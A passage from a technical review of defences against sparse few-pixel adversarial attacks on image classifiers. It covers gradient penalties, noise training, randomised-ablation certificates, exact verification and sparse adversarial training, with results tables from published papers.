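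The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 without reducing clean accuracy. On MNIST it cut the average Jacobian norm by a factor of 4.4, from 0.14 to 0.0315, but the distance grew by a factor of only 1.7. If the first-order formula is roughly right, the gaps between logits must have shrunk by a factor of about 2.7, which cancelled much of the benefit.

An L2 gain of this size suggests little protection against sparse attacks. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the L2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image is at most 55.4, so 3.42% of it is at most 1.9. That is only slightly more than the L2 change from turning one black pixel white.

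Jakubovitz and Giryes also ran JSMA, with up to 80 steps on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. Each step changed one pixel by an amount that depended on a strength $\varepsilon$, so the attack limited both the number and size of the changes. If all 200 steps hit different pixels, they would change about a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image.

The paper plots accuracy against $\varepsilon$, and its text gives only the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty did better than the input-gradient penalty, the cross-Lipschitz penalty and adversarial training. On MNIST, it did worse than the input-gradient penalty but better than the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The paper attributes the MNIST result to the mismatch between the Jacobian penalty, which uses the L2 norm, and the L0 attack. But the input-gradient penalty also uses the L2 norm, so the mismatch can't explain why that penalty did better.

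Saturated outputs might explain it. With $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$, $z_c$ for its logit and $y_c$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_c (p_c-y_c)\,\nabla_x z_c .$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is close to zero whenever the network is confident and correct, however sensitive its logits are. A network can therefore reduce the input-gradient penalty by becoming more confident. Higher confidence could also stall a version of JSMA that uses probabilities, as happened with defensive distillation. Repeating the attack with rescaled logits would show whether confidence was what stalled it.

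*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty, combined with adversarial training, gave very good robustness against FGSM and JSMA. This result does not isolate the effect of the penalty. According to the survey, each of the two methods nearly doubles the computation needed for training.

In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) penalise the gradient's direction instead of its size. Their method aligns the gradient with the image, so changes perpendicular to the image have no first-order effect on the loss. This reasoning doesn't cover most single-pixel changes. With colour values scaled from −1 to 1, as in their experiments, a change to one colour value is perpendicular to the image only if that value was exactly 0.

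They show a one-pixel attack on a single CIFAR-10 image, where networks trained in six different ways were similarly vulnerable, but give no success rates. They conclude that gradient-based regularisers probably offer little protection against gradient-free attacks. This is plausible, but one image is far too little evidence to support it.

Their dense results also show signs of gradient masking. The aligned network kept 74.6% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 19.4% under APGDT, a stronger targeted version. Their adversarially trained network kept 28.0% under APGDT. The results table is hard to trust, though, because it lists the undefended network at 0% accuracy under APGDT but 86% under AutoAttack, an ensemble that normally includes APGDT.

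A regulariser can also protect against several attacks but fail against one that changes a single coordinate at a time. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) train a network to represent two images similarly only if their pixels are similar. On CIFAR-10, this improved robustness to Gaussian noise, to FGSM attacks computed on another network, and to the Boundary Attack, which searches for small L2 changes. It did not help against SimBA, which changes one pixel value or one frequency component at each step and keeps the change if the network becomes less confident. SimBA does not set a limit on how many pixels it changes, so this result is only weak evidence about L0 attacks.

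### Low-rank and L1 weight penalties

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training makes a network's weight matrices sparser and closer to low rank. A low-rank layer responds to only a few independent combinations of its inputs. They tried to produce the same structure without adversarial training, using an L1 penalty to encourage sparsity and a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) to encourage low rank. They report that this improved robustness significantly, especially in convolutional networks, but less than adversarial training did.

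Langenberg and colleagues consider L-infinity attacks on a linear classifier, assuming that all images lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Projecting the classifier's weights onto that subspace leaves its score for every image unchanged. They prove that the projection can't reduce L-infinity robustness as long as the projected weights are at least as sparse as the original weights, measured by the ratio of their L1 norm to their L2 norm.

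The same projection can make a one-pixel attack stronger. If four weights are each 0.5 and all images are multiples of (5, 3, 1, 1), the projected weights are about 0.69, 0.42, 0.14 and 0.14. Their sum falls from 2 to 1.39, which weakens a dense attack by 31%. But the largest weight rises from 0.5 to 0.69, so a one-pixel attack can be 39% stronger. Success against dense attacks is therefore no reason to expect these penalties to help against sparse ones.

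### Dropout, augmentation and noise under a one-pixel attack

Dropout sets randomly chosen hidden values to zero during training, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. It doesn't penalise any norm of the input gradient, and one changed pixel can affect many hidden values at once, so dropout puts no obvious bound on what an attacker can do.

*Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* provides some indirect evidence. In it, Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt attacked three CIFAR-10 architectures, two of which contain dropout. They trained each architecture on the original images, on images they had rotated, shifted, sheared, zoomed and mirrored, and on a dataset with added copies containing Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.05). The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at one pixel, both for the same 1,000 test images.

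| Architecture | Dropout | Original images | Augmented | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | one layer, 30% | 80.1%, 44.3% | 84.1%, 53.7% | 49.8%, 27.9% |
| Network in Network | two layers, 50% | 85.4%, 47.2% | 83.0%, 48.4% | 85.0%, 58.0% |
| VGG16 | none | 81.5%, 28.8% | 82.5%, 34.1% | 84.1%, 39.5% |

VGG16, the only architecture without dropout, was the most vulnerable when trained on the original images. It also differs from the others in depth and in its large fully connected layers, so the lack of dropout may not have contributed to its vulnerability. Training each architecture with and without dropout would be a much better test.

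The comparisons within each row are more informative, because the architecture stays the same. Robust accuracy rose in five of six cases. Gaussian noise gave the largest gains, nearly 11 points for both Network in Network and VGG16. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Network in Network and rose by 2.6 points for VGG16. With 1,000 images, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain gains this large, but it could easily explain the 1.2-point gain from augmenting Network in Network.

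Differences between training runs are harder to rule out, since there was only one network of each kind. The augmented networks also trained for only 70 epochs, while the others trained for 100. The same noise left the all-convolutional network with a clean accuracy of only 49.8%, so the effect of the noise depends on the architecture or on how well a particular run goes.

The attack used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes and combines them to find ones that further lower the probability of the correct class. With a population of 400 and up to 100 generations, it used up to about 40,000 evaluations per image. The exhaustive first step of Croce and Hein's attack needs only 8,192, and it would have found every image that the network misclassifies when one pixel is set to an extreme colour. Like other attacks that use probabilities, differential evolution may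 also work less well on a more confident network.

Even so, the results for Gaussian noise are direct evidence that training without attacks can reduce vulnerability to one changed pixel with little or no loss of clean accuracy. They do not show how much of the gain would remain with ten changed pixels, where ordinarily trained networks fail almost completely.

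## Training on images with most pixels removed

A classifier that recognises an image from a tenth of its pixels cannot depend heavily on any one pixel. Training on incomplete images is therefore the most promising way to resist sparse attacks without training on attacks. But a missing pixel does less harm than a wrong one. In the earlier linear example with five weights of 0.2, setting features to the neutral value of ½ can lower the score to zero but not below, whereas setting three of them to 0 flips the label.

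### Erasing squares and dropping colour values

Cutout, a common augmentation as generic as random cropping, blanks out a random square in each training image. Published tests of Cutout-trained networks on whole images under strong sparse attacks are hard to find. *CertMask* (2025) fine-tunes its networks with Cutout and certifies their predictions, but it also masks parts of the image at test time. Its certificates cover only square patches, not scattered pixel changes.

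Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) removed much more of the image in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*. They set randomly chosen colour values to mid-grey, using a new mask for each image in every epoch, and applied random masks at test time too. A 110-layer ResNet had 93.9% clean accuracy on whole CIFAR-10 images. When they dropped 90% of the colour values in training and testing, the same architecture had 81.1%. Training with a random drop rate between 0% and 100% for each image raised this to 83.0%.

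They attacked the network trained with random drop rates, using an L0 budget of 3% of the "total number of pixels". That is 31 pixels on CIFAR-10, or 92 colour values if they counted each value separately, as they did for their masks. The paper plots the results without giving numbers in the text. Accuracy under attack rose with the drop rate used at test time. When they averaged the outputs over ten masks and rejected images with uncertain outputs, accuracy under attack roughly matched clean accuracy at high drop rates.

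There are good reasons to doubt that the network was this robust. When the network rejects an attacked image, it hasn't given the image its correct label, so the result is not directly comparable with robust accuracy. The attack also followed a gradient averaged over only ten masks. At a drop rate of 90%, the probability that all ten masks remove a given colour value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so each gradient estimate contained no information about roughly a third of the colour values.

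Randomly dropping values does not reduce the share that the attacker has changed. Under either reading of the budget, a 90% mask keeps about 307 of the 3,072 values, including about nine that the attacker changed. Any protection would have to come from the attacker not knowing which of the changed values will remain. Later tests of these networks under Sparse-RS or sAA are hard to find.

### A certificate from a majority vote

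Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, used random masks to prove robustness. Their method, randomised ablation, works as follows:

1. Train a base network on images that keep only $m$ randomly chosen pixels.
2. At test time, draw many random samples of $m$ pixels from the image and classify each one.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

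The base network has to distinguish a removed pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi added three input channels containing the inverted colours. A black pixel has ones in the extra channels, while a removed pixel has zeros in all six. Filling removed pixels with the average colour worked almost as well.

Suppose an attacker changes $r$ of an image's $d$ pixels. A sample that contains none of the changed pixels is identical to the sample from the original image, so the base network gives it the same label. Of the $\binom{d}{m}$ possible samples, $\binom{d-r}{m}$ avoid all the changed pixels. A random sample therefore contains at least one of them with probability

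$$\Delta_r=1-\frac{\binom{d-r}{m}}{\binom{d}{m}} .$$

In the worst case, all of these samples voted for the winning class before the attack and vote for the same rival afterwards. The winning class then loses a share $\Delta_r$ of the votes. If its original share was $p$, it keeps its majority whenever

$$p>\tfrac12+\Delta_r .$$

This holds for any base network and any colours the attacker chooses. Classifying every possible sample is impossible, so Levine and Feizi calculated a lower confidence limit for $p$ from 10,000 random samples. Each certificate is therefore correct with at least 95% probability.

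For a CIFAR-10 image with $d=1{,}024$ and $m=75$, the formula gives these requirements:

| Changed pixels | Samples with a changed pixel | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 57.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 | 41.4% | 91.4% |
| 9 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | more than 100% |

The method can certify predictions against at most 9 changed pixels, and only if no more than 0.3% of the samples receive another label. With 10 changed pixels, the attacker can affect more than half of the samples, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough for certification.

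### Fewer pixels per sample

Keeping fewer pixels makes a sample less likely to contain a changed one. The limit is roughly $0.69\,d/m$ pixels, so cutting $m$ to a third about triples the limit. But the base network then sees less of each image and makes more mistakes. The table shows Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18 base network, and the limits from the formula.

| Pixels kept | Largest certifiable change | Accuracy on one sample | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
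|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27 pixels | 57.7% | 68.4% | 6 pixels |
| 50 | 13 | 68.3% | 74.2% | 7 |
| 75 | 9 | 74.1% | 78.3% | 7 |
| 100 | 6 | 77.9% | 80.9% | 6 |
| 125 | 5 | 80.5% | 83.3% | 5 |
| 150 | 4 | 83.2% | 85.2% | 4 |

A median certificate of 7 pixels means that, for at least half of all test images, including misclassified ones, the vote is correct and certified against changes to up to 7 pixels. When 100 or more pixels are kept, the median equals the limit, so at least half of the images get the largest certificate the formula allows. With 25 kept pixels, the limit is much higher, but too few images have a large enough majority to benefit.

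Randomised ablation lowers clean accuracy. Without ablation, the same ResNet-18 had 93.0% accuracy, about 15 points more than the vote with 75 kept pixels. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 pixels, or 2% of the image, gave 61.0% clean accuracy, compared with 76.2% for an unprotected ResNet-50. The median certificate was 16 pixels overall and 33 pixels among images with a certificate for the correct class, just below the limit of 34. These ImageNet results come from 400 images.

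Clean accuracy dropped much less on MNIST. Keeping 45 of the 784 pixels gave 96.7% clean accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network, and a median certificate of 8 pixels. With only 5 pixels kept, clean accuracy fell to 32.3%.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST classifier with the Pointwise Attack. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence in their comparison. The median certificate covers changes to 8 pixels, so in the median case an attacker needs to change between 9 and 31. These tests used only 275 images, though Levine and Feizi counted every abstention as a success for the attacker.

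The figure of 31 is probably too high. Beliaev and colleagues ran Sparse-RS, a stronger attack, on Analysis by Synthesis, the earlier defence from that comparison. With a budget of 12 pixels, they measured a robust accuracy of 45%, well below the 78% reported previously. They could not run Sparse-RS on randomised ablation, so its effect on that defence is unknown, though the certificates would still hold.

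### Tighter bounds and better use of the votes

The majority condition is stricter than necessary because it treats all the losing votes as if they belonged to one rival. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the winner and the runner-up, the winner stays ahead whenever

$$p_1-p_2>2\Delta_r ,$$

since the attack can take at most $\Delta_r$ from one and give the same amount to the other. Suppose the winner has 60% of the votes and nine other classes share the rest equally. With 75 kept pixels, the majority condition certifies one changed pixel and the runner-up condition certifies four. The limit of 9 pixels stays the same, because the gap between two shares can't exceed 100%.

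Levine and Feizi had derived this condition but did not use it in their experiments. Jia, Wang and colleagues proved in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that a slightly refined version is the best possible for a single predicted label. For any given vote shares, there is a base network for which changing one pixel more than the certified number makes the vote fail or tie. Larger certificates therefore require better votes or some knowledge of the base network.

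The refinement itself barely changed certified accuracy. Most of the gain came from estimating the shares of all classes jointly, which gives a better limit on the runner-up's share. The table shows certified accuracy on 500 images from each dataset, with 50 pixels kept per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. It includes two other voting methods that add noise to the image instead of removing pixels.

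| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 1 pixel | ImageNet, 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.8% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Random colour values | 18.8% | 0% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Randomised ablation | 70.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Randomised ablation, joint estimate | 74.6% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% |

The method with random colour values comes from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). It replaces many of the values with random ones, and the base network's input doesn't mark which values are real. Levine and Feizi calculate that, for ImageNet-sized images with uniformly distributed values, a sample with removed values carries more than twice as much information as one with random replacements, even when it keeps slightly fewer original values.

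Gaussian noise is the more generic choice, since it isn't designed for sparse attacks, but it gives almost no L0 certificates. The certificate limits the L2 length of a change, and changing a single pixel can reach that limit. This is consistent with the gains from training with Gaussian noise under a one-pixel attack, because an image without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable.

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) replaced the random samples with fixed ones. They divided the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image among 115 small networks, giving each eight or nine pixels spread evenly over the image. A changed pixel can alter only one network's vote, which narrows the gap between two classes by at most two votes. A lead of 30 votes therefore withstands 14 or 15 changed pixels, depending on how ties are broken.

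This gave a median certificate of 11 pixels. Adding a run-off, in which every network chooses between the two leading classes, raised the median to 13, with a clean accuracy of 62.4%. Randomised ablation reached a median of 7 with Levine and Feizi's certificate and 10 with Jia and colleagues' certificate.

At a median of 10 pixels, the fixed division had 75.0% clean accuracy and randomised ablation had 64.7%. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Zhong and Liu tested had 93.9% clean accuracy but only 0.5% robust accuracy at 10 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd's networks had about 19 points lower clean accuracy but at least 49 points higher robust accuracy. The difference in architectures can hardly explain so large a gain.

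Some protection remains when the attacker can change more pixels. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports that randomised ablation that kept 25 pixels had a certified accuracy of 13.3% against any 25 changed pixels. When it kept 50 or more, certified accuracy was zero, which follows from the formula. Hammoudeh and Lowd obtained 28.2% after choosing the number of kept pixels on validation images, and 36.4% with Jia and colleagues' certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method reached 41.0% with 180 networks.

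The fixed division is also much faster. Certifying one CIFAR-10 prediction took 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomised ablation with 100,000 samples.

### Training or voting

The proof behind randomised ablation holds however the base network was trained, so any certificate from the same vote with an ordinary network would still be valid. But an ordinary network would probably misclassify most images with 93% of their pixels missing, so few images would get a certificate. Training on masked images makes correct votes more common, while the vote limits how much a changed pixel can affect the outcome.

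Hammoudeh and Lowd's results support this explanation. Each of their networks always receives the same few pixels, so none trains on random masks, yet their certificates are larger. Hosseini and colleagues also reported different levels of robustness for one trained network, depending on how many values they dropped at test time. Since the training was the same, those differences come from the test-time masks or from how well the attack works against them.

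Training on masked images was not even effective against overfitting. With 75 pixels kept per image, Levine and Feizi's base network had 99.3% accuracy on masked training images and 74.1% on masked test images. The network had memorised the training set even though it never received a complete image. Voting over many masked versions of each image then added about four percentage points of clean accuracy.

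Masked training could still make a network more robust when it classifies a whole image once, without a vote. None of the experiments above tests this. A test would need two otherwise identical networks, one trained on masked images and one on complete images, with sAA run on both without masks.

Hosseini and colleagues observed that in the network trained only at a drop rate of 90%, the first layer's filters put most of their weight on the central pixel and passed slightly different copies of the image to the next layer. Unlike the smoother filters that weight decay gave the small 2018 network, a filter concentrated on one pixel can't average out an error in that pixel. This gives some reason to doubt that training on images with most pixels removed protects against sparse attacks.

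Randomised ablation is tailored to sparse attacks. The defender must choose $m$ with a pixel budget in mind, and the certificate relies on the attacker leaving most pixels untouched. A dense attack changes every pixel, so $\Delta_r=1$ and the guarantee disappears. Hosseini and colleagues also report gains against L2 and L-infinity attacks, which would suggest more general protection, but their attack on those networks used the same average over ten masks. The certified results therefore show that a defence designed for sparse changes can work without adversarial training, but they are not evidence that weight decay would work too.

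### Proofs for a single network

Recent work certifies single networks directly, without masks or votes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, use linear functions to bound the network's outputs over all permitted images. They find the minimum of a linear lower bound on the margin by taking its value on the original image and subtracting the $k$ largest losses that individual pixels allow, as in the worst-case attack on a linear classifier. If the result is still positive, no attack that changes at most $k$ pixels can succeed. This calculation made an existing exact verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems.

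If the bound is too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) does this by requiring some of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen part of the image, which tightens the bound for each case. It keeps splitting until each case is either proven safe or narrowed to one specific set of $k$ pixels, which it passes to an exact solver.

One small MNIST network correctly classified 94 of a sample of 100 images. At 5 pixels, known attacks broke 27 of the 94 and the verifier proved the other 67 safe, so robust accuracy on the sample was exactly 67%. At 6 pixels, it was between 55% and 62%.

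The method does not yet work for networks of the usual size. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested it on ten images, using a network with 4,852 neurons and a budget of 3 pixels. The network classified nine correctly, known attacks broke four of those, and the verifier certified four of the remaining five. By a similar count, a ResNet-18 has roughly half a million neurons.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) avoids this search by training classifiers whose decision regions are boxes aligned with the pixel axes, so distances to the regions are easy to compute. The method worked on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, but such classifiers are harder to train on more complex data.

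Exact verification could isolate the effect of a regulariser on small networks. Researchers could train MNIST networks that differ only in weight decay, or only in whether their training images had missing pixels, and compare their verified robustness. Any difference would then come from the trained networks, not from how well an attack handled their gradients or the scale of their outputs.

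## Adversarial training with dense and with sparse perturbations

A regulariser that resists sparse attacks has to be compared with two kinds of adversarial training. Dense adversarial training is the more common defence and may also help against sparse attacks. Sparse adversarial training targets them directly and has produced the highest robust accuracies so far, although evaluations with the usual attacks overstate these accuracies.

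### What dense training does for sparse robustness

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested nine published CIFAR-10 networks that had been adversarially trained on dense perturbations. At 20 pixels, robust accuracy under sAA was 5.2% to 8.9% for the five networks trained on L-infinity attacks and 4.7% to 13.7% for the four trained on L2 attacks. Under GRS, the ranges were 3.1% to 8.5% and 6.4% to 11.8%, respectively. An ordinary network scores zero at this budget, so dense training gives some protection, but not much.

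The gain is much larger at smaller budgets. The table shows robust accuracy under sAA for an ordinary 18-layer ResNet and two dense-trained ones.

| Pixel budget | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| 15 | at most 0.1% | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| 20 | at most 0.1% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 | at most 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

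Galloway and colleagues argued that adversarial training tends to worsen weaknesses other than the one it targets. Here, however, training against dense perturbations raised two networks' accuracy under five-pixel attacks by 39 and 54 percentage points. Both networks also trained on images from generative models, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

SparseFool's designers drew a less favourable conclusion in 2019, finding that L-infinity training only slightly increased the number of pixels their attack had to change. The two results are compatible, because a few extra pixels per image make a large difference at a fixed budget of five. In the table, three pixels or fewer are enough to break half of all images on the ordinary network, five or fewer on the L-infinity network, and between six and ten on the L2 network.

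Input gradients suggest why dense training helps here even though it made the classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s depend on a few pixels. Lunk and colleagues found that L-infinity training shrinks the gradient and concentrates it only a little, so the smaller gradient can reduce vulnerability to sparse attacks more than the concentration increases it. The digit classifier was trained on much larger perturbations, and its weights became far more concentrated.

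In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) make the stronger claim that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. They attacked nine architectures on four image datasets, limiting the $\ell_p$ norm of the change for $p$ between 1 and 2. For each network, they set the limit so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. Their evidence is that successful attacks generally changed more pixels after adversarial training, and some changed almost the whole image.

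The experiment doesn't establish this, because none of the attacks had a pixel budget. An attack needs a larger limit to reduce a more robust network's accuracy to a third. Using all of a larger L1 limit also means changing more colour values, since none can move by more than 1. A different attack might still succeed with very few pixels, as 20-pixel attacks did on the nine CIFAR-10 networks. The adversarial training also drew $p$ at random from the same range for each attacked image, so it included changes close to the L1 case, and the experiment wasn't a pure test of transfer from dense attacks.

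Training on L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes, transfers better to 20-pixel attacks. In *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) measured 16.8% and 16.9% robust accuracy under sAA for two networks trained this way. They note that the L1 norm is the closest convex substitute for a pixel count and that L1 attacks are often fairly sparse. But turning a black pixel white adds 3 to the L1 norm, so the training limit of 12 allows only four such changes. The two networks also had low clean accuracies of 80.7% and 76.2%.

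### ImageNet and the XCiT exception

Transfer is weaker on ImageNet. The next table gives robust accuracy under sAA for an ordinary network and the four L-infinity-trained networks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Papers led by Salman and Wong introduced the convolutional ones.

| Network | Training | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 17.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
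| ResNet-18 (Salman) | L-infinity | 11.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | L-infinity | 19.1% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | L-infinity | 16.9% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | 46.1% | 28.4% | 14.7% |

At 50 pixels, dense training raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 5 points. At 20 pixels, one dense-trained ResNet-50 did slightly better than the ordinary network and the other slightly worse. Dense training usually lowers clean accuracy considerably on ImageNet, and robust accuracy counts images misclassified before the attack as failures. The loss of clean accuracy matters most at small budgets, where an ordinary network still classifies some attacked images correctly.

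XCiT-S12, a transformer that mixes information across feature channels, did far better than the ResNets. Its robust accuracy at 50 pixels was 26.4% under GRS, and 23.4% counting an image as broken if either GRS or sAA succeeded. The comparison included no ordinarily trained XCiT, so the architecture may explain much of the difference. Duhme and colleagues also found that transformers, especially vision transformers (ViTs), resisted attacks with $p$ near 1 better than convolutional networks did. But on CIFAR-10, a dense-trained XCiT had only 8.9% robust accuracy at 20 pixels under sAA, barely above the other L-infinity networks.

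### How sparse adversarial training works

Zhong and colleagues use sPGD to attack the training images. Their basic method, sparse adversarial training (sAT), repeats four steps on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of 128 images and give each one random pixel scores and colour changes.
2. Choose at random between the projected and unprojected versions of sPGD.
3. Run the attack for 20 iterations, with a budget of 120 pixels per image.
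4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

sTRADES generates its attacks in the same way but uses a different loss for the weight update. It adapts TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. For an image $x$, its attacked version $z$ and the correct label $y$, the loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z)\big).$$

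The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output probabilities for the clean and attacked images, which is zero when they match. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. sAT trains the network only on attacked images, whereas sTRADES also trains it to classify clean images correctly.

Training at 120 pixels may seem odd for a network that has to withstand 20. Zhong and colleagues chose this number after training sTRADES networks with different budgets and measuring their robust accuracy at 20 pixels under sAA:

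| Training budget | 20 pixels | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 20 pixels | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

A short attack often misses the most damaging set of 20 pixels, but a larger pixel budget makes the attack more likely to include them. Zhong and colleagues' later work on one-step training supports this explanation. When the budget exceeds 120 pixels, or 12% of the image, robust accuracy falls again.

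Other details of the training attack matter almost as much. Using only the projected version of sPGD gave 41.5%, using only the unprojected version gave 39.4%, and switching between them every five epochs gave 51.5%. Restarting once the selected pixels had stayed the same for three iterations, as sPGD normally does, gave 51.7%. Waiting for ten iterations gave 61.7%, because an attack with only 20 iterations needs time to refine a selection of pixels.

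The defender therefore has to choose not only the kind of attack in advance, but also its budget and search method.

### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Networks trained with sPGD look much more robust than they are when tested with sPGD. The table gives results from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* for the sAT and sTRADES networks at 20 pixels on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

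| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| sPGD, stronger version | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| sAA | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| sAA and GRS combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

sAT seems more than twice as robust under sPGD alone as under Sparse-RS. The two sPGD runs contribute almost nothing to sAA on these networks, so the ensemble is in effect a single random search, and GRS is a useful addition to it. On the sTRADES network, GRS broke 100 images that sAA missed, while sAA broke 33 that GRS missed. A longer run of an earlier version of GRS lowered robust accuracy to 55.3%, so these upper bounds were still falling.

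The gradients on these networks are misleading. Among images that had survived almost 1,000 search steps, the correlation between the effect of adding a pixel predicted from the gradient and the actual effect was −0.29 for sAT and −0.13 for sTRADES, compared with 0.10 to 0.28 for the nine dense-trained CIFAR-10 networks. Using the gradient's signs to choose among a pixel's eight extreme colours also found the most damaging one no more often than chance. A network can lower its loss in sparse adversarial training by becoming more robust or by making sPGD select harmless pixels, and these networks seem to have done both.

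### Attacks with clustered pixels

A patch test shows that even sAA overstates the robustness of these networks. Zhong and colleagues adapted sAA to attack square patches. An sTRADES network trained on scattered pixels had a robust accuracy of 46.7% when the attack could change two 3 × 3 patches. Two such patches contain 18 pixels, so a 20-pixel budget allows all of these attacks. The network's clean accuracy of 89.8% suggests that it is the one that scored 61.7% at 20 pixels. If so, its true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 46.7%.

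The drop is far larger on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. There, an sAT network had a robust accuracy of 61.2% under the usual sAA with 200 pixels, but 10.0% when the attack could change two 10 × 10 patches. The patches also contain 200 pixels, so the network's true robust accuracy to 200-pixel changes on the tested images is at most 10.0%. The usual sAA missed these perturbations because it searches for individual pixels and is unlikely to select a solid block.

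Scattered pixels harmed ordinary networks more than patches did, reducing their robust accuracy to 0.0% on both datasets, compared with 1.7% against the two small patches on CIFAR-10 and 4.0% against the two larger ones on ImageNet. Sparse adversarial training had protected the networks mainly against the pixel arrangements that its own attack tended to produce. Training on patches raised robust accuracy against patches to 72.3% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on ImageNet.

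These results partly support Galloway and colleagues' concern that adversarial training leaves a network vulnerable to attacks it hasn't trained on. The sTRADES network still did far better against patches than an ordinary network did. The dense-trained networks might also score lower against patches than against scattered pixels.

### Clean accuracy by method

The next table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under the usual sAA, using CIFAR-10 results from Zhong and colleagues. The ranges cover several published networks. PGD0 training is an earlier form of sparse adversarial training that uses a weaker attack, combined with either the ordinary adversarial loss or TRADES. In the last three rows, the 10-pixel and 20-pixel results come from different networks, each trained for its own budget.

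| Training | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity, four networks | 84.6% to 92.4% | 22.6% to 25.0% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| L2, four networks | 89.8% to 95.2% | 30.6% to 43.8% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| L1, two networks | 76.2% to 80.7% | 43.2% to 45.9% | 16.8% to 16.9% |
| PGD0, two losses | 77.5% to 90.6% | 13.9% to 15.1% | 2.4% to 4.5% |
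| sAT | 86.4% and 84.5% | 57.4% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 71.6% | 61.7% |

sTRADES does better than sAT on both measures and costs about four points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. PGD0 training had less robust accuracy at 20 pixels than any of the dense-trained networks. Training on the right kind of change therefore helps little if the training attack is weak.

Adversarial training need not lower clean accuracy, as the L2 network with 95.2% shows, although that network was larger than a ResNet-18 and was trained with images from a diffusion model. On the ImageNet subset, sAT had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training (86.2% compared with 83.0%), but with only 500 test images the difference could be chance. On German traffic signs, sAT had 99.8% clean accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary network, and 85.4% robust accuracy at 600 scattered pixels.

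On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, sTRADES lowered clean accuracy from 74.3% to 70.9% and raised robust accuracy at 10 pixels from 0.1% to 50.2%. sAT lowered clean accuracy to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy to 41.6%.

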